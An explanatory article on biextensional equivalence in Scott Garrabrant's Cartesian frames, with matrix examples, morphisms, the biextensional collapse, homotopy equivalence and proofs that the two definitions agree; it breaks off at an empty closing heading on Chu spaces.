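# Biextensional equivalence in Scott Garrabrant's Cartesian frames

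## Cartesian frames and the maps between them

Biextensional equivalence is a relation between Cartesian frames, which are matrices that describe a situation with an agent's options as rows and an environment's options as columns. Two frames are biextensionally equivalent if removing duplicate rows and columns from each leaves the same matrix, apart from the names and order of the rows and columns. Scott Garrabrant, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, introduced the relation on 28 October 2020.

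Biextensional equivalence belongs to a larger theory, which Garrabrant set out in twelve posts titled *Cartesian Frames* in October and November 2020. In September 2021, Daniel Herrmann and Josiah Lopez-Wild, of the University of California, Irvine, joined him in a paper for philosophers, also titled *Cartesian Frames* (2021). Decision theorists mostly evaluate acts on a given list, whereas the paper is about the lists themselves. An equivalence between frames is a view about when two lists of options, each paired with its own list of circumstances, count as the same.

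### Many ways to divide the same worlds

Garrabrant hoped to replace models that begin with an agent, an environment and a channel between them. One example is Marcus Hutter's cybernetic agent model, in which the agent sends out actions step by step and receives observations in return. Garrabrant (2020) counted this model among the precursors of his own theory in a talk titled *Cartesian Frames*. In *Introduction to Cartesian Frames* (2020), the post that opened the sequence on 22 October, he objects that traditional models treat agent and environment as primitive, with a simple and stable relation of input to output. He also objects that they assume one way of dividing the world into variables, and provide no way to switch to another or move between levels of description.

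Anyone who builds a model with outputs as a basic ingredient must first decide what counts as an output. A speaker's output, for example, could be the movement of the mouth or the words. The modeller must also decide what counts as the agent. Garrabrant and colleagues note that one can treat a whole corporation, its sales department, or one assistant in that department as a single agent, and each choice puts different things into the environment.

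Garrabrant starts from the set of possible worlds and adds a first-person perspective to it. His basic notions are an agent's ability to choose freely between options, the ways those options can correspond to world histories, and a notion of when two histories count as the same in some coarser model. He aims to derive inputs, outputs and time from this structure, and hopes the derived versions will tolerate approximation and depend less on exactly where one draws the agent's boundary. The boundary is part of the frame, and the same worlds admit many frames, none of which is the true one.

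Cartesian frames make a strong assumption, that the agent chooses freely among its options. Decision theory has a precedent for this in Richard Jeffrey, who defined an act as a proposition that the agent has the power to make true. But a deterministic physics contains no set of open options, so a frame can only describe the situation from the chooser's point of view. A frame also records only what the agent could do, not what it will or ought to do, though utilities can be added later. Rohin Shah, who summarised the sequence for the *Alignment Newsletter*, warned readers not to expect a result that would let them look at a neural network and find agents inside it.

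### Rows, columns and worlds

A Cartesian frame is defined over a set W of possible worlds, each a complete outcome at a chosen level of detail. The frame is a triple C = (A, E, ·), where A is a set of options for the agent, E is a set of options for the environment, and · is a function that assigns a world a·e in W to each pair of an a in A and an e in E. A and E can be infinite, but when both are finite, the frame can be written as a matrix with a row for each a, a column for each e, and the world a·e where they cross. Cartesian frames are Chu spaces, which mathematicians already knew and Garrabrant interprets in terms of agency.

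The matrix looks like the table of a two-player game, with worlds in place of payoffs. A column can represent the weather, what other people do, or a possibility the agent is uncertain about, so it need not be a player's move. Garrabrant calls the rows "possible agents" and the columns "possible environments". He avoids calling a row an "action" because a row is a whole way the agent can choose to be and may contain a policy for several contingencies.

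The image of a frame is the set of worlds that appear in its matrix. It may not include every world in W.

The introductory post uses the example of an agent who may or may not carry an umbrella on a day that may be rainy or sunny. There are four possible worlds: ur (umbrella, rain), us (umbrella, sun), nr (no umbrella, rain) and ns (no umbrella, sun).

| | rain | sun |
|---|---|---|
| umbrella | ur | us |
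| no umbrella | nr | ns |

This agent decides without knowing the weather. If the agent can look outside first, it gains two conditional policies, so the frame has four rows.

| | rain | sun |
|---|---|---|
| umbrella | ur | us |
| no umbrella | nr | ns |
| umbrella only if it rains | ur | ns |
| umbrella only if it is sunny | nr | us |

No two of the four rows are identical. The matrix represents the agent's knowledge of the weather only through which rows it includes, and nothing in it represents eyes or a window.

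The matrix does not show which rows are basic options and which are compounds of them. We could treat the first two rows as basic and build the last two from them, but Garrabrant points out that one could equally begin with "match the weather" and "go against the weather". Carrying an umbrella regardless is then a compound policy, since it means matching the weather if it rains and going against it if the sun shines.

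The same four worlds can also appear in other frames. The frame of a powerless bystander has a single row, (ur, nr, us, ns), so the environment determines which world results. The frame of an agent who controls both the weather and the umbrella has four rows and a single column. Both frames have the same image as the two above, so a frame's image does not determine how control is divided between agent and environment. The agent also does not have to exist in every column. Garrabrant adds a third column to the umbrella frame for a meteor that strikes before the agent's birth. Every row has the same entry in that column, a fifth world m.

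### Morphisms

A morphism is a map between two frames over the same W. Let C = (A, E, ·) and D = (B, F, ⋆). A morphism from C to D is a pair of functions (g, h), with g: A→B and h: F→E, such that

a·h(f) = g(a)⋆f for every a in A and every f in F.

Garrabrant and colleagues illustrate this with a driver who can take the seaside road or the highway. The seaside road is quick and has a fine view in sunshine. Under cloud it is quick but has no view, and in rain it is slow and has no view. The highway is always quick. The entries are numbers that measure how much the driver likes each outcome, so W here is a set of utilities, which the definition permits.

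| | rain | cloud | sun |
|---|---|---|---|
| seaside | 1 | 5 | 7 |
| highway | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The driver then discovers a country road, as fast as the highway, with a nice view and no sensitivity to the weather.

| | rain | cloud | sun |
|---|---|---|---|
| seaside | 1 | 5 | 7 |
| highway | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| country | 6 | 6 | 6 |

There is a morphism from the first frame to the second in which g sends each of the two old roads to the road of the same name, and h sends each kind of weather in the new frame to the same weather in the old one. The old frame has two rows and the new one has three columns, so the equation must hold in six cases. For the seaside road and rain, the left side is the old frame's entry and the right side is the new frame's entry, and both are 1. The other two seaside cases give 5 = 5 and 7 = 7, and the three highway cases all give 5 = 5. The row (6, 6, 6) is not involved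 because g sends nothing to it.

No morphism runs the other way. Such a morphism would have to send the country road to some row of the old frame, and the equation would require every entry of that row to be 6, but the old frame contains no 6.

Garrabrant describes a morphism from C to D as an interface through which the agent of C can interact with the environment of D, which explains why g runs forward and h backward. The agent chooses an option a from C, but only rows of D can be used in D, so g sends a to the row g(a). The circumstances are given by a column f of D, but the agent's own options have defined results only against columns of C, so h sends f back to the column h(f). The resulting world can then be found in either matrix, and the equation requires the two results to agree. If h ran forward as well, from E to F, any column of D that h missed would be unconstrained, and the agent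 could meet circumstances with no counterpart in its own frame.

A morphism from C to D therefore supplies a counterpart in D for every row of C and a counterpart in C for every column of D. D may have extra rows, and C may have extra columns. This supports a second reading of the morphism, that D's agent is at least as strong as C's, with more options or fewer circumstances to worry about.

The second post of the sequence, *Additive Operations on Cartesian Frames* (2020), illustrates this reading with a student who has a test the next day. If she ignores the test, she always gets a C+. If she studies, her grade depends on whether she oversleeps and whether her teacher is typical or unusually demanding. Yesterday she could also have planned to copy another student's answers for a sure A+, so yesterday's frame has one more row than today's. If she knew today that the teacher was demanding,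 her frame would have one fewer column. Today's frame has a morphism to each of these two frames, but neither of them has a morphism to the other, because the better-informed student's frame has no row that guarantees an A+ and no column to match the typical teacher. Some agents therefore cannot be compared by strength in this sense. Garrabrant knew of no efficient general method for telling whether a morphism exists between two frames, and he conjectured that the problem might be NP-complete, which would place it among the hardest problems whose solutions are easy to check.

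If (g₀, h₀) is a morphism from C₀ to C₁ and (g₁, h₁) is a morphism from C₁ to C₂, their composition is (g₁∘g₀, h₀∘h₁). The functions on environments compose in reverse order because each maps the target frame's environments to the source frame's. Every frame also has an identity morphism, which sends each row and each column to itself.

Two frames can describe different situations even when morphisms run both ways between them, making each agent at least as strong as the other, as a small example in the same post shows. In the frame below, the default outcome is w₀, and w₁ occurs only if agent and environment both do their part, as in a handshake.

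| | column 1 | column 2 |
|---|---|---|
| row 1 | w₀ | w₀ |
| row 2 | w₀ | w₁ |

The handshake frame has maps to and from a smaller frame with one row, one column and the single entry w₀. The map to the smaller frame sends both rows to the only row, and sends the only column back to column 1, where every entry is w₀. The map from the smaller frame sends its row to row 1, and sends both columns back to the only column. All the equations read w₀ = w₀, yet w₁ is possible only in the handshake frame. This can happen because "stronger" covers both having more options, as the handshake frame's agent does, and facing an environment that can interfere less, as the smaller frame's agent does.

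### Relabelling and its limits

Isomorphism is a much stricter standard. Two frames C and D are isomorphic, written C ≅ D, if there is a morphism (g, h) from C to D in which g and h are both bijections, meaning that each function pairs the elements of its two sets one to one with none left over. The inverse functions then form a morphism from D back to C, and the two frames differ only in the names and order of their rows and columns. If someone lists sun before rain in the umbrella frame and calls the rows "prepared" and "unprepared", the result is isomorphic to the original. The worlds cannot be renamed, so corresponding entries must be identical.

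Isomorphism ignores labels, but it still depends on how many times each row appears. For example, the first umbrella frame could have separate rows for carrying the umbrella in the left hand and carrying it in the right, even though the worlds in W don't specify which hand is used.

| | rain | sun |
|---|---|---|
| umbrella, left hand | ur | us |
| umbrella, right hand | ur | us |
| no umbrella | nr | ns |

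The agent can bring about exactly what it could before. As Garrabrant and colleagues put the intuition, two acts that lead to exactly the same outcomes are, for the agent, one act. Yet this frame has three rows where the original had two, no bijection exists between a set of three and a set of two, and so the frames are not isomorphic. The same count defeats isomorphism whenever one adds a copy of a row to a finite frame with at least one row, and a copied column has the same effect. (An infinite frame can escape: if it already has infinitely many copies of a row, one more makes no difference to the count.)

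There are morphisms in both directions between the two umbrella frames. One sends both hands to "umbrella", the other sends "umbrella" to either hand, and both are the identity on the weather. But if morphisms in both directions were enough for equivalence, the handshake frame would also count as equivalent to the frame where only w₀ can happen.

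## Removing duplicate rows and columns

Biextensional equivalence is looser than isomorphism but stricter than having morphisms in both directions. Garrabrant defines it in *Biextensional Equivalence*, the third post of his sequence, using a standard way to remove duplicate rows and columns from a frame.

### The collapse of a frame

Let C = (A, E, ·) be a frame. Rows a₀ and a₁ are identical if a₀·e = a₁·e for every e in E, and columns e₀ and e₁ are identical if a·e₀ = a·e₁ for every a in A. The symbol for both relations is ~. A frame is biextensional if no two rows are identical and no two columns are identical. The term comes from the theory of Chu spaces, where a matrix without duplicate columns is "extensional" and a matrix without duplicate rows is "separated".

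Two rows of C belong to the same class if they are identical, and likewise for columns. The biextensional collapse of C, written Ĉ, has one row for each class of rows and one column for each class of columns. The entry in the row for the class of a and the column for the class of e is a·e.

That rule takes one member from each class, so it makes sense only if every choice gives the same world. Suppose a₀ ~ a₁ and e₀ ~ e₁. Then a₀·e₀ = a₁·e₀, because the two rows agree in every column, and a₁·e₀ = a₁·e₁, because the two columns agree in every row. Therefore a₀·e₀ = a₁·e₁, and the collapse is well defined.

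The rows and columns can be merged in either order. Two columns that differ must differ in some row, and merging identical rows leaves one copy of that row, so the columns still differ. Identical columns stay identical, since merging rows changes no entry. Merging the rows once and the columns once is therefore enough. *Big Toy Models* (Abramsky, 2009) states the corresponding fact for Chu spaces: if the columns are already distinct, merging the rows leaves a biextensional space. Removing a row that has no copy, however, can make distinct columns identical, as happens to the two columns of the handshake frame when its second row is removed.

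Abramsky was already using the name "biextensional collapse" eleven years before Garrabrant's post. *Properties preserved by classes of Chu transforms* (2024) explains that every Chu space has a biextensional collapse because both kinds of duplication are equivalence relations, and the members of each equivalence class can always be merged into one.

Merging rows and merging columns give morphisms in opposite directions. Sending each row to its class gives a morphism from C to the frame with merged rows. Sending each column to its class gives a morphism into C from the frame with merged columns, because the function on environments runs backward. A commenter on the post observed that there is therefore no obvious morphism from C to Ĉ. Building one requires choosing a representative column from each class, and the choice is arbitrary. The difficulty does not arise for Abramsky, who collapses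 only spaces without duplicate columns. Garrabrant's second definition of the equivalence, which uses maps and is called homotopy equivalence, works with any choice of representatives.

### Comparing frames by their collapses

Two frames C and D are biextensionally equivalent, written C ≃ D, if Ĉ ≅ D̂. The umbrella frame with separate rows for the left and right hands is therefore equivalent to the frame with a single umbrella row.

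Each class of equivalent frames contains exactly one frame without duplicates, up to isomorphism. The class of C contains at least one, because Ĉ has no duplicates and is therefore isomorphic to its own collapse, which makes it equivalent to C. If D is another frame in the class without duplicates, then D ≅ D̂ for the same reason, and D̂ ≅ Ĉ because D is equivalent to C, so D ≅ Ĉ. One can think of Ĉ as the standard form for the class, as 1/2 is for 2/4 and 3/6.

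Garrabrant's own example in the post has two frames with three rows and three columns each.

| C₀ | column 1 | column 2 | column 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| row 1 | w₀ | w₁ | w₁ |
| row 2 | w₂ | w₃ | w₃ |
| row 3 | w₀ | w₁ | w₁ |

| C₁ | column 1 | column 2 | column 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| row 1 | w₂ | w₃ | w₂ |
| row 2 | w₀ | w₁ | w₀ |
| row 3 | w₂ | w₃ | w₂ |

C₀ and C₁ are the same size and contain the same four worlds, but they are not isomorphic. World w₂ appears once in C₀ and four times in C₁, and reordering rows and columns can't change how often a world appears. In C₀, row 3 repeats row 1 and column 3 repeats column 2. Deleting both repeats leaves the rows (w₀, w₁) and (w₂, w₃). In C₁, row 3 repeats row 1 and column 3 repeats column 1, and deleting them leaves the rows (w₂, w₃) and (w₀, w₁). These two matrices differ only in the order of their rows, so C₀ ≃ C₁.

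A comment on the post describes the relation as a set of permitted moves, which are copying a row or column and deleting a row or column that is a copy of another. Deleting the repeated row and column of C₀, then adding a second copy of the row (w₂, w₃) and a second copy of the first column, gives C₁.

Comparing images is often a quicker way to show that two frames are not equivalent. The collapse removes only duplicate rows and columns, so every world in the matrix of C is still in the matrix of Ĉ, and equivalent frames must have the same image. The handshake frame has image {w₀, w₁} and the one-entry frame has image {w₀}, so they are not equivalent, although there are morphisms in both directions between them.

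If two frames have the same image, comparing their numbers of distinct rows and columns can still show that they are not equivalent. The four umbrella frames without a meteor or a choice of hands all have the image {ur, us, nr, ns}, and none of them has duplicate rows or columns. The agent who decides without knowing the weather has a frame with two rows and two columns. The agent who looks outside first has four rows and two columns, the bystander has one row and four columns, and the agent who controls everything has four rows and one column. These sizes all differ, so no two of the frames are equivalent.

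Two frames can pass both tests without being equivalent. For example, the handshake frame and the frame with rows (w₀, w₁) and (w₁, w₀) are both two by two, have no duplicate rows or columns, and have the image {w₀, w₁}. But w₁ appears once in the first and twice in the second, so they are not isomorphic. Frames without duplicate rows or columns are equivalent only if they are isomorphic, so these two are not equivalent.

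### Frames with one row, one column or neither

In a frame with a single row, each column has only one entry, so two columns are identical whenever they lead to the same world. For example, the row (w₀, w₁, w₀) collapses to (w₀, w₁). The collapse of any one-row frame has exactly one column for each world in the image, so two one-row frames are equivalent if and only if they have the same image. As in the umbrella example, the agent has no influence on which world results.

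Frames with a single column behave the same way, with the roles reversed. The collapse has one row per world in the image, and the agent picks a world from that set. Garrabrant describes this agent as powerful, facing no obstacles except that it must choose from the set.

A frame has an empty image exactly when it has no rows or no columns. These frames fall into three classes, which differ in whether rows, columns, or both are missing, so their sizes distinguish them but their images don't. If a frame has columns but no rows, all its columns are identical, since there is no row in which two of them could differ. They merge into one, which gives the frame Garrabrant calls 0, with no rows and one column. A frame with rows but no columns collapses in the same way to ⊤, with one row and no columns. A frame with neither is null, which has no duplicates to remove.

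The frames 0 and ⊤ belong to the one-column and one-row families, respectively. Garrabrant interprets a one-column frame as an all-powerful agent committed to staying within a set S of worlds. If S is empty, no option keeps the commitment, and the frame is 0. He interprets a one-row frame as a bystander to whom the environment has promised that the world will be in S. If S is empty, no environment can keep the promise, and the frame is ⊤.

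### Reasons for treating copies as one

Garrabrant and colleagues adopt the relation to set aside inessential details of a frame and keep the structure that matters for decisions. Their intuition about acts with the same outcomes justifies merging rows. Merging columns needs a companion argument. If two circumstances lead to the same world whatever the agent does, which one holds cannot affect the agent's reasons for choosing one option over another.

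Leonard Savage's decision theory rules out duplicate acts by definition. His influential 1954 book on choice under uncertainty defined an act as a function from states of the world to consequences, so two acts with the same consequence in every state are the same act. A row of a Cartesian frame is likewise a function from E to W, but the definition of a frame allows several members of A to share one function. *Functors and Coarse Worlds*, the fifth post of Garrabrant's sequence, explains that a set of functions from E to W cannot represent a frame with duplicate rows, because a set contains each of its members only once. But every frame is biextensionally equivalent to one built from such a set, so an agent can be treated, up to biextensional equivalence, as a set of functions from environments to worlds.

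In the post that introduced the relation, Garrabrant gives a more philosophical reason for valuing it. The relation lets him be "less realist" about possible agents and possible environments, and care only about differences between possible worlds. Being realist about rows would mean that two rows could be different even if they gave the same world in every column. Garrabrant sees little reason to do this when the division into agent and environment is only one of many ways to divide the same worlds.

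Garrabrant also writes that working up to equivalence means ignoring multiplicity among "possible worlds and possible environments". "Possible worlds" must be a slip for "possible agents", because equivalent frames are over the same W, and neither the collapse nor an isomorphism merges or renames a world.

Merging duplicate rows in a matrix from quantum mechanics recovers the standard notion of a pure state. Quantum mechanics represents the state of a system by a non-zero vector. Abramsky builds a matrix with these vectors as rows and yes-or-no questions about the system as columns, where each entry is the probability of the answer "yes". No two columns are identical, but many rows are. He proves that two vectors have the same row exactly when one is a multiple of the other. The collapse therefore has one row for each line of vectors through the origin, and physicists already count each such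 line as a single pure state. Merging the rows loses no physical information because the duplicates came only from the notation.

### Duplicates depend on what the worlds record

Someone might object that two options with the same outcome can still differ in ways that matter, such as in what the agent is thinking. Garrabrant answers with an example in which the agent chooses whether to think about green or red and, separately, whether to take a walk. The environment is either safe or has bears. One can describe this situation with eight possible worlds.

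| | safe | bears |
|---|---|---|
| green, home | w₀ | w₁ |
| green, walk | w₂ | w₃ |
| red, home | w₄ | w₅ |
| red, walk | w₆ | w₇ |

Here w₀ and w₄ differ only in the colour the agent is thinking about. All eight entries are different, so no rows or columns merge. One can also describe the situation with four worlds that leave out the thought.

| | safe | bears |
|---|---|---|
| green, home | w₈ | w₉ |
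| green, walk | w₁₀ | w₁₁ |
| red, home | w₈ | w₉ |
| red, walk | w₁₀ | w₁₁ |

Now the third row repeats the first and the fourth repeats the second, so the collapse has two rows, one for staying home and one for walking.

These two frames are not equivalent to each other, although the post presents them in its section on equivalence. A reply to a reader's question in the comments explained that their images have no world in common. The first frame also has four distinct rows, while the second has two. The frames describe the same situation at different levels of detail, and equivalence applies only between frames at the same level.

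A modeller who thinks the colour matters can record it in the worlds, which makes the rows different. Garrabrant points out that worlds can include facts about the inside of the agent as well as the environment, so the rows don't need to record such facts separately.

This answer depends heavily on the choice of W. If the worlds record which option the agent took, no two rows are identical in a frame with at least one column. If W has only one member, every frame with at least one row and one column reduces to a single entry. Whether two acts count as the same therefore depends on how outcomes are described, and the equivalence does not help anyone choose that description. Two people who disagree about whether a private thought makes an act different will disagree about W, but they can both accept the rule for merging duplicates.

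Leaving out a detail does not always produce duplicates. In a footnote, Garrabrant considers a third version, in which the worlds include the colour of the thought, but include whether there are bears only if the agent goes for a walk. The rows become (w₁₂, w₁₂), (w₁₃, w₁₄), (w₁₅, w₁₅) and (w₁₆, w₁₇). The two columns agree when the agent stays home but differ in the two rows for walking. Columns merge only if they agree in every row, so this frame has no duplicates.

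### Coarser worlds

The step from eight worlds to four is an example of coarsening. Let p be a function that sends each world in W to a world in a less detailed set V. Coarsening a frame over W means replacing every entry a·e with p(a·e). The result is a frame over V with the same sets of rows and columns. If every world in V comes from at least one world in W, V is a coarse version of W.

Garrabrant and colleagues illustrate this with a person who can either ask for chocolate or not. The environment determines which snacks are available: only oranges, only apples, oranges and chocolate, or apples and chocolate. Each world specifies which snack the person gets.

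| | oranges | apples | oranges and chocolate | apples and chocolate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ask for chocolate | orange | apple | chocolate | chocolate |
| don't ask | orange | apple | orange | apple |

This frame has no duplicates. Now suppose that the person enjoys both fruits equally, at level 2, and chocolate more, at level 3. Let p replace each snack with its level of enjoyment. The rows become (2, 2, 3, 3) and (2, 2, 2, 2). The first two columns are identical and so are the last two, so the collapse is a smaller frame.

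| | fruit | fruit and chocolate |
|---|---|---|
| ask for chocolate | 2 | 3 |
| don't ask | 2 | 2 |

Coarsening produces duplicate columns here, rather than the duplicate rows of the bear example. The person no longer needs to consider which fruit is available, because only the presence of chocolate affects the choice. The paper presents this as a way to simplify a detailed decision problem by dropping circumstances that have become irrelevant.

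Equivalent frames remain equivalent after coarsening. If two rows of C agree in every column, they still agree after p is applied to every entry, and the same holds for columns. The coarsened version of C is therefore the coarsened version of Ĉ with some extra copies of rows and columns, and likewise for D and D̂. If Ĉ and D̂ are isomorphic, the same pair of bijections makes their coarsened versions isomorphic, so the coarsened versions of C and D are equivalent. A modeller can remove duplicates at a detailed level without affecting later comparisons at a coarser one, though coarsening may create new duplicates to remove.

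The converse fails, since coarsening can make inequivalent frames equivalent. A shop that never has apples has only two columns, oranges and oranges with chocolate, and its rows are (orange, chocolate) and (orange, orange). This frame is not equivalent to the original fruit frame, because "apple" is missing from its image. After coarsening, its rows are (2, 3) and (2, 2). This matrix is also the collapse of the coarsened fruit frame, so the two coarsened frames are equivalent, and the original frame can't be recovered from the matrix alone. Coarsening can also change what an agent counts as able to observe.

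*Functors and Coarse Worlds* includes a construction for going back to the detailed level. Since several detailed worlds may correspond to one coarse world, Garrabrant lets the environment decide which of them occurs. In the fruit case, the environment decides whether level 2 stands for an apple or an orange, while level 3 can only stand for chocolate. Each of the small frame's two columns then splits into two, which gives the original fruit frame with its columns in a different order. Coarsening that frame again gives two copies of each column of the small frame, so the result is equivalent to the small frame but not isomorphic to it.

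Recovering the original fruit frame worked only because the environment determined the fruit from the start. If the person could have chosen between an apple and an orange, coarsening would have erased that choice, and the construction would have assigned it to the environment.

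## The definition by maps, and why it gives the same answer

The definition by collapse removes duplicates from each frame's matrix before comparing the two. Garrabrant's other definition compares the original frames through morphisms. Requiring morphisms in both directions is not enough, because the handshake frame and the one-entry frame have them but are not equivalent. Garrabrant therefore also requires that applying one morphism and then the other takes each row and column back to itself or to a duplicate of itself.

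### Homotopic morphisms

To state that condition exactly, Garrabrant defines when two morphisms are the same up to duplicates. Let (g₀, h₀) and (g₁, h₁) be morphisms from C = (A, E, ·) to D = (B, F, ⋆), where each g is the function on rows and each h is the function on columns. They are homotopic if (g₀, h₁) is also a morphism.

The definition mentions only one of the two possible mixed pairs, but the other comes for free. If (g₀, h₁) is a morphism, then for every a in A and f in F,

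g₁(a)⋆f = a·h₁(f) = g₀(a)⋆f = a·h₀(f).

The outer two equalities hold because the original pairs are morphisms, and the middle one holds because the mixed pair is. The first and last expressions are therefore equal, so (g₁, h₀) is also a morphism.

The same line shows how homotopy relates to duplicates. The rows g₀(a) and g₁(a) of D are identical because they give the same world in every column. Likewise, h₀(f) and h₁(f) are identical columns of C. Conversely, if g₀(a) and g₁(a) are identical rows for every a, then g₀(a)⋆f = g₁(a)⋆f = a·h₁(f), so the mixed pair is a morphism. Two morphisms are therefore homotopic exactly when they differ only in which duplicates they map to.

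Garrabrant's example of two morphisms that are not homotopic uses this frame.

| | e₀ | e₁ |
|---|---|---|
| a₀ | w₁ | w₀ |
| a₁ | w₀ | w₁ |

It has two morphisms to itself: the identity, and one that swaps both the two rows and the two columns, which leaves the matrix unchanged. A mixed pair would swap the columns but not the rows. For a₀ and e₀ the morphism equation would then be a₀·e₁ = a₀·e₀, or w₀ = w₁, which is false. Homotopic morphisms can differ only in which of several duplicate rows or columns they pick, so two different morphisms from a frame without duplicates to itself are never homotopic.

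The word "homotopic" comes from topology, where it describes two continuous maps when one can be continuously deformed into the other. Garrabrant and colleagues suggest thinking of the mixed pair as such a deformation. The comparison is loose, since this deformation has only one intermediate step.

The proofs below also use the fact that every morphism sends identical rows to identical rows. Suppose b₀ and b₁ are identical rows of D, and (j, k) is a morphism from D to a third frame. In any column f of that frame, the row j(b₀) has the same world that b₀ has in column k(f) of D. The row b₁ also has that world in column k(f), so j(b₀) and j(b₁) agree in column f. So replacing a morphism in a composition with a homotopic one gives a composition homotopic to the original.

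### There and back

C and D are homotopy equivalent if there are morphisms φ from C to D and ψ from D to C such that ψ∘φ is homotopic to the identity morphism on C and φ∘ψ is homotopic to the identity morphism on D. If the compositions had to equal the identities, C and D would be isomorphic. The weaker condition allows a composition to send a row to a different row, provided the two are duplicates.

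The handshake frame fails this test against the one-entry frame. Any round trip from the handshake frame passes through the one-entry frame's single row, so it sends both of the handshake frame's rows to the same row. That row would have to be identical to both (w₀, w₀) and (w₀, w₁), which is impossible.

A case that passes needs only two distinct worlds, x and y. Let C have one column, e, and let D have two copies of e.

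| C | e |
|---|---|
| a₁ | x |
| a₂ | y |

| D | f₁ | f₂ |
|---|---|---|
| b₁ | x | x |
| b₂ | y | y |

The morphism φ: C→D sends a₁ to b₁ and a₂ to b₂, and sends both columns of D back to e. In either column, the morphism equation becomes x = x for the first row and y = y for the second. The morphism ψ: D→C sends b₁ to a₁ and b₂ to a₂, and sends e back to f₁, though the other column of D would also work. Both equations hold again.

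The composite ψ∘φ sends each row of C to itself and takes e to f₁ and back to e, so it is the identity on C. The composite φ∘ψ also sends each row of D to itself, but it takes both f₁ and f₂ to e and then to f₁, so it is not the identity on D. It is homotopic to the identity if its function on rows, paired with the identity function on columns, is a morphism. Since φ∘ψ leaves every row in place, this pair is the identity morphism. C and D are therefore homotopy equivalent, although they are not isomorphic.

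The last step works for any frames. A round trip that leaves every row in place is homotopic to the identity, no matter how it moves the columns.

### The proof that the definitions agree

Two frames are homotopy equivalent if and only if their collapses are isomorphic. Garrabrant first proves this for frames without duplicates, then extends it to all frames by showing that each frame is homotopy equivalent to its collapse.

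Suppose that C and D have no duplicates and that φ = (g, h) and ψ = (j, k) make them homotopy equivalent. The round trip from C sends a row a to j(g(a)). Because the round trip is homotopic to the identity, j(g(a)) and a are identical rows, so they are the same row, since C has no duplicates. The same reasoning in D gives g(j(b)) = b for every row b, so g is a bijection with inverse j. On columns, the round trip from C sends e to h(k(e)), which is identical to e and therefore equal to it. Similarly, k(h(f)) = f for every column f of D. So h is also a bijection, and φ is an isomorphism. Conversely, an isomorphism and its inverse compose to the identities, so isomorphic frames are always homotopy equivalent.

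Now let C be any frame. To build a morphism from C to Ĉ, send each row to its class, and send each class of columns back to one of its members. To build a morphism from Ĉ to C, send each class of rows to one of its members, and send each column of C back to its class. Both pairs satisfy the morphism equation because all the members of a class have the same entries. The round trip from Ĉ goes from a class to a member and back to the same class, so it is the identity. The round trip from C may replace a row by another member of its class, but the two are identical, so this round trip is homotopic to the identity. Hence C is homotopy equivalent to Ĉ. (If there are infinitely many classes, picking a member of each relies on the axiom of choice.)

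Homotopy equivalence is transitive. Suppose C₀ is homotopy equivalent to C₁, and C₁ to C₂. Composing the morphisms gives a round trip from C₀ through C₁ to C₂ and back the same way. The middle part, from C₁ to C₂ and back, is homotopic to the identity on C₁. Replacing it with that identity leaves the round trip from C₀ to C₁ and back, which is homotopic to the identity on C₀. The same argument works starting from C₂.

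C is homotopy equivalent to Ĉ, and D to D̂. So if C and D are homotopy equivalent, Ĉ and D̂ are too, and since Ĉ and D̂ have no duplicates, they are isomorphic. Conversely, if Ĉ and D̂ are isomorphic, they are homotopy equivalent, and therefore so are C and D. Garrabrant can therefore use the symbol ≃ for both homotopy equivalence and biextensional equivalence.

Garrabrant keeps both definitions because the one by collapse is easier to use with matrices and the one by maps is easier to use in category theory, the branch of mathematics that studies objects through the maps between them. For example, deleting one row and one column from each of the two three-by-three frames in Garrabrant's post shows that they are equivalent. With the definition by maps, one would have to find a morphism in each direction, check nine equations for each, and then check nine more for each of the two mixed pairs.

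The definition by maps is easier to use when a frame comes from a general construction and there is no explicit matrix to inspect. In one proof, Garrabrant and colleagues compare a frame C with a larger frame that has the same rows. The larger frame has a column for each pair of a morphism (g, h) from C to D and a column f of D, and that column's entry in row a is g(a)⋆f. By the morphism equation, this entry equals a·h(f), so the new column is a copy of the column h(f) of C. If every column of C equals h(f) for some morphism and some f, the two frames should be equivalent. The proof sends each pair to h(f) in one direction, and sends each column e to some pair with h(f) = e in the other. Both maps leave the rows fixed, so both compositions are homotopic to the identity, and the proof doesn't need to describe the classes of duplicates.

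### Is there a canonical map to the collapse?

The morphism from C to Ĉ in the proof depends on arbitrary choices. Rischel, a reader of the post, wanted to know whether one could avoid them, and asked in *All of Eigil Rischel's Comments + Replies* whether the collapse satisfies a universal property, which would characterise Ĉ by the maps between it and other frames. Garrabrant replied that the right way to think about the collapse in category theory is as a reflector.

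A reflector would assign to each frame C a frame R without duplicates and a morphism r: C→R. For every morphism f from C to a frame D without duplicates, there would have to be exactly one morphism g: R→D such that f equals r followed by g. Rischel objected that no choice of representatives seemed natural. Garrabrant was not sure, but thought that the collapse met Wikipedia's definition, which requires a suitable r to exist but not to be unique.

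A small example shows that the collapse is not a reflector, whichever r one picks. Let C have one row and two columns, e₁ and e₂, with x in both places. Its collapse is the one-entry frame (x). There are two morphisms from C to (x): u₁, which sends the only column of (x) back to e₁, and u₂, which sends it back to e₂. The only morphism from (x) to itself is the identity, so if r is u₁, following r with a morphism from (x) to itself always gives u₁, and u₂ does not factor through r. Likewise, if r is u₂, then u₁ does not factor through r.

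No other frame R without duplicates could take the place of the collapse either. If u₁ and u₂ both factored through a morphism r: C→R, R would need one column that r sends back to e₁ and another that r sends back to e₂. For each of these columns, a morphism from R to (x) would have to send the column of (x) to it, so every entry in it would be x. The two columns would then be identical, which is impossible because R has no duplicates.

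Rischel suggested that each half of the collapse might have its own universal property, and this is correct. Merging only the rows gives a reflector onto the frames without duplicate rows. The map from C to the merged frame sends each row to its class and leaves the columns unchanged, so it requires no arbitrary choices. If (g, h) is a morphism from C to a frame without duplicate rows, then g sends identical rows to identical rows, and therefore to the same row. So g assigns one row to each class, and the morphism factors uniquely through the merged frame.

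Merging only the columns has the mirror-image property, and category theorists call it a coreflection. The canonical morphism runs from the merged frame into C, and every morphism into C from a frame without duplicate columns factors through it in exactly one way. Together, the row and column merges connect C to Ĉ without choosing representatives, but only by a zigzag, with one morphism from C to the frame with merged rows and another from Ĉ to that same frame.

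Treating homotopic morphisms as the same map removes the difficulty. Two choices of representative columns give morphisms from C to Ĉ with the same function on rows, so the morphisms are homotopic. In the example, u₁ and u₂ become one map. Composition is still well defined, because composing homotopic morphisms gives homotopic results. C and Ĉ are now isomorphic, and every map from C to a frame without duplicates factors through Ĉ in exactly one way. This makes Garrabrant's answer correct but not very informative, because maps factor uniquely through any isomorphism.

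### Chu spaces before Cartesian frames

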